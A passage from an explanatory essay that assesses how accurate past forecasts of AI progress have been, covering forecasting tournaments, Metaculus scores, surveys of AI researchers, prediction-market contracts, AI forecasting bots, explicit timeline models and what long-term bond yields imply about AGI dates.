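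Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it showed no advantage over continuing the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Still, the result is a good reason to compare any forecast of AI progress with a simple trend line.

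### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus is open to anyone, so its record is separate from that of selected superforecasters. In an early example, before the AI company DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Metaculus members gave a 30% chance that a program would beat a professional player, according to Astral Codex Ten. Afterwards, they gave 90%. The 30% forecast had a Brier score of 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

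In 2023, Metaculus scored the forecasts on all its settled AI questions: 64 yes-or-no questions (10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people) and 88 questions about a number or date (13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people). The table includes the track-record-weighted forecast, which the site has since retired. Lower scores are better.

| Questions | Ordinary community forecast | Forecast weighted by track record | Forecaster who knows nothing |
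|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 questions about a number or date (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to whole probability curves. A curve for when an AI system will arrive gives the chance that it arrives by each date, such as 2027 or 2028. CRPS averages the Brier scores of all these yes-or-no forecasts. Metaculus members scored much better than a flat curve that treats every value in the range as equally likely.

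The best achievable Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. If an event has a 30% chance and a forecaster says 30%, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, and nobody can expect to do better without more information. Critics had called Metaculus's record on yes-or-no questions "near chance" because its score of 0.207 isn't far below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Metaculus ran simulations that assumed its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the forecasts still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time by luck alone.

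This record is evidence that the forecasters weren't just guessing, but it doesn't establish that they are good at predicting AGI dates. The questions covered a wide range of subjects, including export bans, funding and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warned that a good record across them doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular question.

An average score also doesn't show whether forecasters expect too much or too little. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked for this bias in 69 settled questions that had carried cash prizes. The forecasts were unbiased overall, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly too high, but that could have been chance.

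Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. The computing questions were mostly about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which researchers mainly use for simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. The underestimates on benchmarks are more relevant to AGI.

Forecasts that were too high were often much too high. When the true value was below the median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. In a calibrated set of forecasts, four times as many results should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

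Members did worse in this tournament than on the site's other questions about numbers and dates, with an average logarithmic score of 0.70 against 2.17 (higher is better). A Metaculus employee called the comparison unfair because many of the tournament's questions had closed to forecasts more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve. The employee pointed out that even a perfect forecast for the total of two dice would beat a flat one only two times in three.

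### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. OpenAI's o3 model came out while the survey was open and raised three of the starting scores. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

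| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3's release, if different) | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
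| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These forecasts were much better than those from the 2022 tournament. Respondents expected a little over half the improvement that occurred on Cybench and about three-quarters of it on OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, measured from o3's score, they expected nearly twice the improvement that occurred. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the actual result, very close to the intended rate. However, the 684 intervals covered only five outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of good calibration than their number suggests.

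Luck also helped make the overall median forecast accurate for FrontierMath, the benchmark where o3 changed the starting score most. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3's release and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors offset each other when the forecasts were combined.

The respondents did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. The main error was underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2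 billion.

The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

Lists of predictions by individuals are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The wrong ones included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

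A hit rate of 48% or 20% is hard to judge without knowing how bold the predictions were. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out, even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The ledger also focuses on the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Hit-or-miss grading counts a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never does.

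Attaching probabilities to forecasts solves part of this problem. *hurtling through 2026* lists five tasks that it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that it gives about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about four tasks from the first group and one from the second.

### Real-money contracts that have settled

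There is much less evidence on how accurately real-money markets forecast AI milestones. Most of the trading is on which company will have the top model on some date, or when a company will release a model. These contracts settle within weeks or months and could provide hundreds of results, but nobody seems to have published an assessment of their accuracy as a group. Even a good record on them would be of limited use in judging AGI forecasts. A contract on the top model depends on which company is ahead, so its price can be right even if every trader is wrong about how fast the field is advancing. A contract on a release date depends mostly on the company's schedule.

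Polymarket ran a contract in 2025 on a basket of AI milestones. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, the contract paid out if none of these happened between 19 September and 31 December 2025:

- *TIME* magazine named artificial intelligence its person of the year;
- GPT-5 scored above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge;
- AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad;
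- an AI model scored at least 90% on FrontierMath;
- AI scored at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

The contract attracted 1,278 traders and $211,000 in volume. It last traded at 99.9 cents, meaning traders were practically certain that none of the five had happened. *TIME* had come close by choosing "the Architects of AI", but traders evidently thought that choosing a group of people didn't count as choosing AI itself.

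Some of the conditions were also easier to bet against than they looked. AI had won Olympiad gold in July, before the period began, and the next Olympiad wasn't until the summer of 2026. The top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was less than half what the contract required, but nine months later it had passed 90%. Traders who bet that nothing would happen were right about 2025, but they could have won even if they were badly wrong about the speed of progress.

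Polymarket also had a contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025, with almost the same wording as the one for 2026. Struct lists 1,000 traders and $358,000 in volume for it, and the last Yes contracts sold for a tenth of a cent. OpenAI made no such announcement that year.

Neither closing price is evidence of foresight, because traders almost knew the outcome by then. A useful test would use the price several months before the deadline. If the OpenAI contract had traded at 10 cents in the spring, its Brier score would have been an excellent 0.01, but a 1% forecast would have scored even better.

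### Too slow on benchmarks and too quick on announcements?

These results may show that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon companies will make dramatic announcements about it. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well. Superforecasters and experts in 2022, Metaculus members in Prieto's tournament, and most of the people whose forecasts Todd scored all underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks.

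The AI Digest respondents are the main exception, since they were roughly right on three of the five benchmarks and too high on one of those. They knew more about AI than most forecasters and were looking only a year ahead, and it's hard to tell how much each of these helped. Todd also follows AI closely but was far too low on FrontierMath over a slightly longer period, so the length of the forecast probably matters.

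The second half of the pattern has very little support. Suppose contracts on AGI announcements typically trade at 12 cents, a price in the range that Kalshi and Polymarket showed for 2026. If that price is right, each contract has an 88% chance of settling as No, so a single No is the expected result. The chance that every contract settles as No falls below 5% only with 24 or more independent contracts, and exchanges have settled far fewer than that on an AGI announcement.

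Forecasts of another kind of announcement suggest that forecasters can underestimate the speed of AI progress. OpenAI publishes ratings of how dangerous its models are in several areas, and the AI Digest respondents predicted whether it would raise these ratings during 2025.

| Rating that OpenAI could raise | Median probability | Did OpenAI raise it? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
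| Chemical, biological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Ability to act autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework.) According to Epoch AI, some respondents thought OpenAI would avoid reporting higher risks. They similarly expected laboratories to hide strong Cybench results to avoid scrutiny, but the laboratories published them.

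Individuals have predicted some milestones too early and others too late. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected one or more companies to claim AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year". The remark by OpenAI's president in September 2026 nearly fulfilled that prediction on time. In the AI Forecast Ledger, the predictions that came too early mostly concerned AI's effects on work, such as agents joining the workforce in 2025.

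People have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on tests and to expect some of its effects in the world, like public concern or the replacement of radiologists, too soon. But forecasters badly underestimated revenue, which is also an effect in the world, so it would be a mistake to correct every AI forecast by moving benchmark dates earlier and everything else later.

### AI systems as forecasters

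AI systems have become good forecasters, which could change how prediction markets work. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each season, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

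| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

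The professionals still had an advantage as individuals. In spring 2026, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in the summer four did. Combining more bots didn't help either, as a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1.

The questions in these tournaments settle quickly. Metaculus's examples from spring 2026 include how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by 15 March. On the 99 questions that both teams answered, the professionals won 64% of the time, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The true average difference was probably between about 5 points in the professionals' favour and 2 points in the bots' favour.

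In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Nine months earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against the best model's 0.101. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. A year before, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that builds such bots, so he has an interest in the result, but the leaderboard is public.

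Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench are a fixed baseline, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, discuss their reasoning and update their answers. This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it applies less to the Metaculus result, which combined ten professionals' forecasts on the same new questions that the bots answered. The Metaculus result still doesn't show how well those ten could have done by working together.

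Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and AI forecasters are shown the current price. *The copier line* reports that 437 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by copying that price. If every entry were as accurate as the market in the long run, chance would have produced only about 13 such results.

An AI system can match superforecasters and still add no information to a market price. Even so, the best bots will probably improve prices on short-term questions, because they make research quicker and easier. Correcting the price in a small market is seldom worth a person's time, but a bot can look at thousands of such markets in a week. Prices for neighbouring deadlines should contradict each other less often and react faster to news.

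Contracts on AGI will probably benefit less from bots. A bot's owner still has to lock up money for years, and bots get no more feedback than people do on questions that take years to settle. Many bots also run on the same few language models, so they could share a mistake about AI progress and push prices the wrong way. The arrival of AGI is also clearly not a traditional forecasting question. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this ability declines on other kinds.

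### From a record over months to a date years away

The best argument for applying this record to AGI dates is that the errors on AI capabilities have mostly been in one direction and probably share a cause. Forecasters repeatedly did not expect a fast trend to continue. The same trend drives progress towards AGI, so if they still underestimate it, their AGI dates are also too late. The 2022 tournament is particularly relevant because its participants were looking about three years ahead, and in December 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI was a little over three years away. Prieto also found that forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

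Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't seem to show whose long-term view is right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, which is more directly relevant, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about what the scores mean, so another year of results may not settle that disagreement.

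Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, with one of the few long-range dates to have come due proving too early. In July 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general AI was January 2026, and the question was still open when that month ended. A single early median proves little, since half of all medians should be too early. But it shows that people can underestimate benchmark progress and still expect AGI too soon if the question includes a condition that nobody is working on.

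A reader who moves a current date earlier because of past errors may also be counting the same evidence twice, since forecasters have seen the same results. Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The Metaculus median moved almost three years earlier in the second half of 2026, so Metaculus members may already have made the correction too.

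On balance, the record of past forecasts is a reason to take the early part of the interval seriously, especially for conditions that resemble a benchmark. It is a much weaker guide to robotics or to what a company will announce. Even if the median is far off, the actual date could still fall within the estimated 50% interval, which runs from about the end of March 2028 to 2035. If the wait from 6 December 2026 were half as long as the median of 15 April 2030 implies, general AI would arrive in August 2028, and if it were twice as long, in August 2033.

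Better evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts will come slowly. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, which is also the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI.

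## Comparing market dates with surveys, models and bond prices

Until those questions settle, a reader can check a market date against forecasts made by other methods. AI researchers have given dates in surveys, tournament participants have forecast similar events, and modellers have extended measured trends. Long-term interest rates, which depend partly on how much growth investors expect, are a more indirect check.

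For the most cited survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Rose Hadshar, with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the AGI dates from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The newest major forecast from a model is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November.

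| Forecast | What AI has to do | Made on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass four tests, one of them assembling a model car | 6 December 2026 | Median April 2030 |
| AI researchers, tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | October 2023 | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, occupations | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | October 2023 | Median 2116 |
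| 2022 tournament | Pass four tests, one of them a video game, with no robotics | October 2022 | Median 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) |
| AI Futures Project | Outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10 November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

These results differ by almost 90 years, but no two rows describe the same event, and the oldest forecast was made four years before the newest. A fair comparison needs similar events and similar forecast dates. The gap between the tournament's 2060 and Metaculus' April 2030 reflects both disagreement between forecasters and AI developments after October 2022.

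### The survey of AI researchers

The 1,714 researchers who answered the question about tasks gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do them all by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Each gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities, so the width of the combined curve partly reflects disagreement between respondents. A log-normal curve through the two published points has a 50% interval from about 2033 to the mid-2080s. Each end of that interval differs from the median wait by a factor of about 2.6, which makes it proportionally as wide as the interval in Metaculus' October 2025 forecast.

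Another 774 researchers answered the question about occupations, and gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. This is strange, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too. Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation of labour also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. Grace and colleagues suggest that some may have ignored that instruction. Respondents also had to consider specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before giving a date for all occupations, which may have made automation seem harder. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

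The format of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the years, and their median for all tasks was 17 years away. The other half received fixed years and gave probabilities, and their median was 34 years away. The published 2047 combines the two with equal weight. A contract series also fixes the years and lets traders set the probabilities, so dates calculated from exchange prices might be somewhat late. Nobody seems to have tested this on traders, who have more time to think and lose money if they are wrong.

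The survey is also two years older than its October 2025 journal publication suggests, because the researchers answered it in 2023. Sarma and colleagues still described it in early 2026 as the most recent large survey of experts. Opinion was already changing quickly in 2023, as the median date for all tasks had been 2060 in the previous survey a year earlier. Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took less than three. The 2047 date is therefore good evidence of what AI researchers thought in 2023, but not of what they think now.

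About 15% of the researchers contacted responded. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that those who didn't held different views and found nothing that would change the results much. The mix of respondents could still affect the date, since people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than the rest.

Newer surveys aren't a direct replacement. Half of AI Digest's respondents, who answered around the start of 2025, expected the event forecast for 2047 to happen by 2030. But they chose to take part in a survey about fast-moving AI benchmarks, so they may have been unusually optimistic.

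The expert panel LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid" scenario for 2030 as the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that experts gave the scenario itself. But an expert who was certain of slower progress, and expected some colleagues to judge it differently, could also have answered 23%. The organisers corrected their report after readers pointed this out.

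### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions well, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The last column below shows their 90% intervals converted to 50% intervals with a log-normal curve, for comparison with Metaculus.

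| Group | Median | 90% interval | Estimated 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (32 to 34 people) | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 | 2047 to 2080 |
| All experts (23 or 24) | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 | 2037 to 2062 |
| Experts on the subject (9) | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 | 2037 to 2062 |

The conditions closely resemble those of the Metaculus general-AI question, with a video game in place of the model car. When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median was 2040, which was 20 years earlier than the superforecasters' date and six years earlier than the experts'. The Metaculus event was probably harder to achieve, so the difference in definitions can't explain why its forecast was earlier.

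The superforecasters' dates now look too late. They gave general AI only a 5% chance of arriving before 2035, so if it arrives by the current Metaculus median, it will fall outside their 90% interval. They also badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

After the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants about events defined by their effects. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the world to a similar degree. They gave only 3.8% to transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Yet the same pool had considered it more likely than not that AI would pass the four tests by 2060. Hadshar notes that nobody was paid for accuracy in the follow-up survey.

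Like some contract prices, the survey answers are also inconsistent across deadlines. When asked about the same burst of growth by 2100, without the term "transformative AI", superforecasters gave 3% and the subject experts gave 5%. The experts had given 15% for the earlier deadline of 2070 when the question used the term, so the label alone seems to have raised their answers.

### Forecasts from explicit models

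A model uses a formula to combine several smaller judgements instead of relying on one overall judgement, so a reader can see which estimate affects the date most. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built an influential early example in 2020. Her model uses the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system, then estimates when someone could afford it. It gave a 46% chance that the computing power would be attainable by 2050. Hadshar and the institute kept Cotra's estimate of the requirement but used superforecasters' views for some of the other inputs, which lowered the chance to about 20%. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

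The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower steps first. Its August 2026 model starts with the date when AI can replace a company's software engineers. The AI Futures Project estimates that date in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the third method needs one formula:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

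Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a twofold speed-up in August, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20 times. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a fourfold speed-up and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which give May 2027. A starting speed-up of 1.2 times, the upper end of a METR study's range, gives May 2029 with Kokotajlo's doubling time. The formula is transparent, but its result varies by two years depending on how far one believes programmers' reports about themselves.

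In November the project changed its forecasts sharply because of one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive distribution in August, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

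All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose on its own over the best human researchers working without AI. The group supports the date with several extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
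| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date when it is also conditioned on AI speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

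Their forecast of a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 is for a further step, AI that can automate all white-collar work. That range is apparently the spread of probabilities within the group, not an interval around a date. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas a market price allows for one. For someone who accepts 50% but sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent the event, the figure to compare with the market is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Metaculus members gave roughly a 25% chance of general AI by the end of March 2028. Part of the gap between 40% and 25% comes from the definitions, because the Metaculus question requires robotics and the white-collar forecast doesn't.

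Two writers who took the METR report seriously thought the update went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli (2026) raised more specific objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, but people who expect AGI late usually doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. Progress in other fields may need data that a laboratory can't produce alone. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, which would explain part of the acceleration.

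His third objection is to the reported speed-ups. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up only about 40% of their team's headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The gap is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest models and the older GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up was probably higher than 1.3.

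### What long-term interest rates imply

In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued from bond prices that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect it to cause a catastrophe also have less reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings, so long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise well before AI has either effect.

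The textbook version of the argument is:

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth

Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% a year, *γ* of 1 and growth of 1.5%, the real rate is 2.5%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries where forecasters expected faster growth had higher long-term real rates, as the theory predicts.

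Investors are not certain, so a reader needs a version with probabilities. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in *T* years, and investors see a chance *P* of transformative AI or a catastrophe before then. Let *k* again be the value of a dollar in that future compared with a dollar otherwise. The expected value of the payment shrinks by a factor of 1 − *P*(1 − *k*), and so:

extra yearly yield = −ln(1 − *P*(1 − *k*)) ÷ *T*

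| Chance within 30 years | Dollar worth nothing (*k* = 0) | Dollar worth half (*k* = 0.5) | Dollar worth double (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.0 points | +0.4 points | −0.7 points |
| 50% | +2.3 points | +1.0 points | −1.4 points |
| 75% | +4.6 points | +1.6 points | −1.9 points |

During 2025 the real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds stayed between 2% and 3%. Investors who were 90% sure that dollars would become nearly worthless within 30 years would have demanded a yield almost 8 percentage points higher than usual, so they did not believe that. A smaller chance is much harder to rule out. If the yield without AI would have been 1.5%, an actual yield of 2.5% is consistent with a 26% chance of such a future. If the yield without AI would also have been 2.5%, the implied chance is zero. Nobody can observe the yield without AI, and central banks, government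 debt and ageing populations all affect it. The actual yield was below zero for much of 2021, and few people attribute its rise since then mainly to AI.

The argument can still be used to test whether bond investors share the views of Metaculus members. The few members who forecast growth after AGI expected 7.4% a year. If investors gave a 75% chance of AGI in about ten years, followed by two decades of such growth, the formula would add about two percentage points to a 30-year yield. Unless the yield would otherwise have been close to zero, investors in 2025 either expected AGI later or expected it to raise growth less.

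In principle, bonds can also give a date. A 50% chance that dollars become worthless within ten years would add 6.9 percentage points to a ten-year yield, but the same chance of it happening only after ten years would add nothing. Comparing yields across maturities is therefore like comparing market contracts with different deadlines, except that yields also reflect everything else that moves interest rates.

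Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. One would expect the opposite if each release made transformative AI seem closer. However, investors may have expected even more from the models. There were also few releases to study, and plenty of other economic news came out in the same weeks.

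The most serious objection is that *k* may be above 1 for many investors, such as those who fear for their jobs. They would save more now, which would lower interest rates, as in the last column of the table. Investors may also want to own assets before AI makes labour less valuable. If such investors dominate the market, low rates are compatible with an early date.

Investors may also be wrong, though by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument, anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise. Such a trader doesn't have to wait for AGI, because bond prices will fall as soon as other investors change their minds. But that could take years, and rates may fall in the meantime for unrelated reasons. Bond prices are therefore decent evidence against a widespread, confident expectation of explosive growth, but weak evidence about when AI will match human abilities.

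### What remains when the definitions match

The tournament gives the clearest measure of how much definitions matter, because the same pool of people answered several questions. The superforecasters gave a 50% probability that AI would pass four tests by 2060, but only 13% that it would replace human labour by 2070. For forecasters like these, a test-based date is likely to be decades earlier than one for transformative AI.

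Large gaps between forecasts remain even when the events are similar. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, gave a 31% chance of AI passing a demanding Turing test by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters had given a 5% chance of AI passing their four tests before 2035. The tournament required more than a Turing test, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap. Published AI researchers and AI Digest's respondents also differed by about 17 years on when machines could do every task.

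One tournament team traced its members' disagreement to how much weight they gave recent progress. Those with early dates extended the trend of the past year or two. Those with late dates pointed to some 75 years of optimistic predictions that had ignored obstacles. Other participants disagreed about whether AGI needed a breakthrough or just larger versions of existing systems. By November 2026 the argument had moved to whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do all other intellectual work. The choice between 2027 and 2030 depends mostly on that question, which agreeing on a definition of AGI won't settle.

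### How independent the methods are

The forecasting methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They argue that the move towards earlier dates is stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods, but tournament teams cited Metaculus, Cotra and an earlier edition of the AI researchers' survey in support of their forecasts, and one team suggested deferring to such sources. Metaculus members' key factors included the AI Futures Project's November post.

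The same problem exists inside a single model. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to his three methods without working out the results beforehand, and was encouraged when they gave nearly the same date in August. But he chose all the inputs himself, and his five-month doubling time partly reflected two other researchers' opinions. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

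If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *c*, the forecasts carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*) independent ones. Four forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation is unknown, but it was probably high in November 2026, when Mowshowitz wrote that many people were revising their dates in response to the METR report. If METR overestimated AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress, all those revisions were too large for the same reason.

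Bond prices probably depend least on the other forecasts, because most government bond traders are thinking about inflation and central banks. The survey of AI researchers is also fairly independent, since the invitations described it only vaguely and most respondents were not forecasters. But bond prices provide little information about dates, and the survey is three years old. A new survey that repeated the question about tasks would be a better check on the Metaculus median than another forecast based on the METR report.

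## Quoting a forecast and using it in a decision

A reader using a forecast to make a decision needs much more than the year. A journalist who opened Metaculus on 30 October 2025 could have written that "forecasters expect AGI in 2033" and given the right year, but a complete quotation has six parts.

| Part | In this example | What readers may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One AI system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car, and reaches set scores in knowledge and coding | The forecast is about their own idea of AGI |
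| Source | Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | People bet money on it |
| Day of the reading | 30 October 2025 | The date is current |
| Median | June 2033 | 2033 is the most likely year |
| Interval, with its level | 50% interval from 13 October 2028 to June 2045 | The date is right to within a year or two |
| Probability by a deadline that matters to the reader | 25% by 13 October 2028 | Nothing will happen before 2033 |

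All six parts fit into three sentences:

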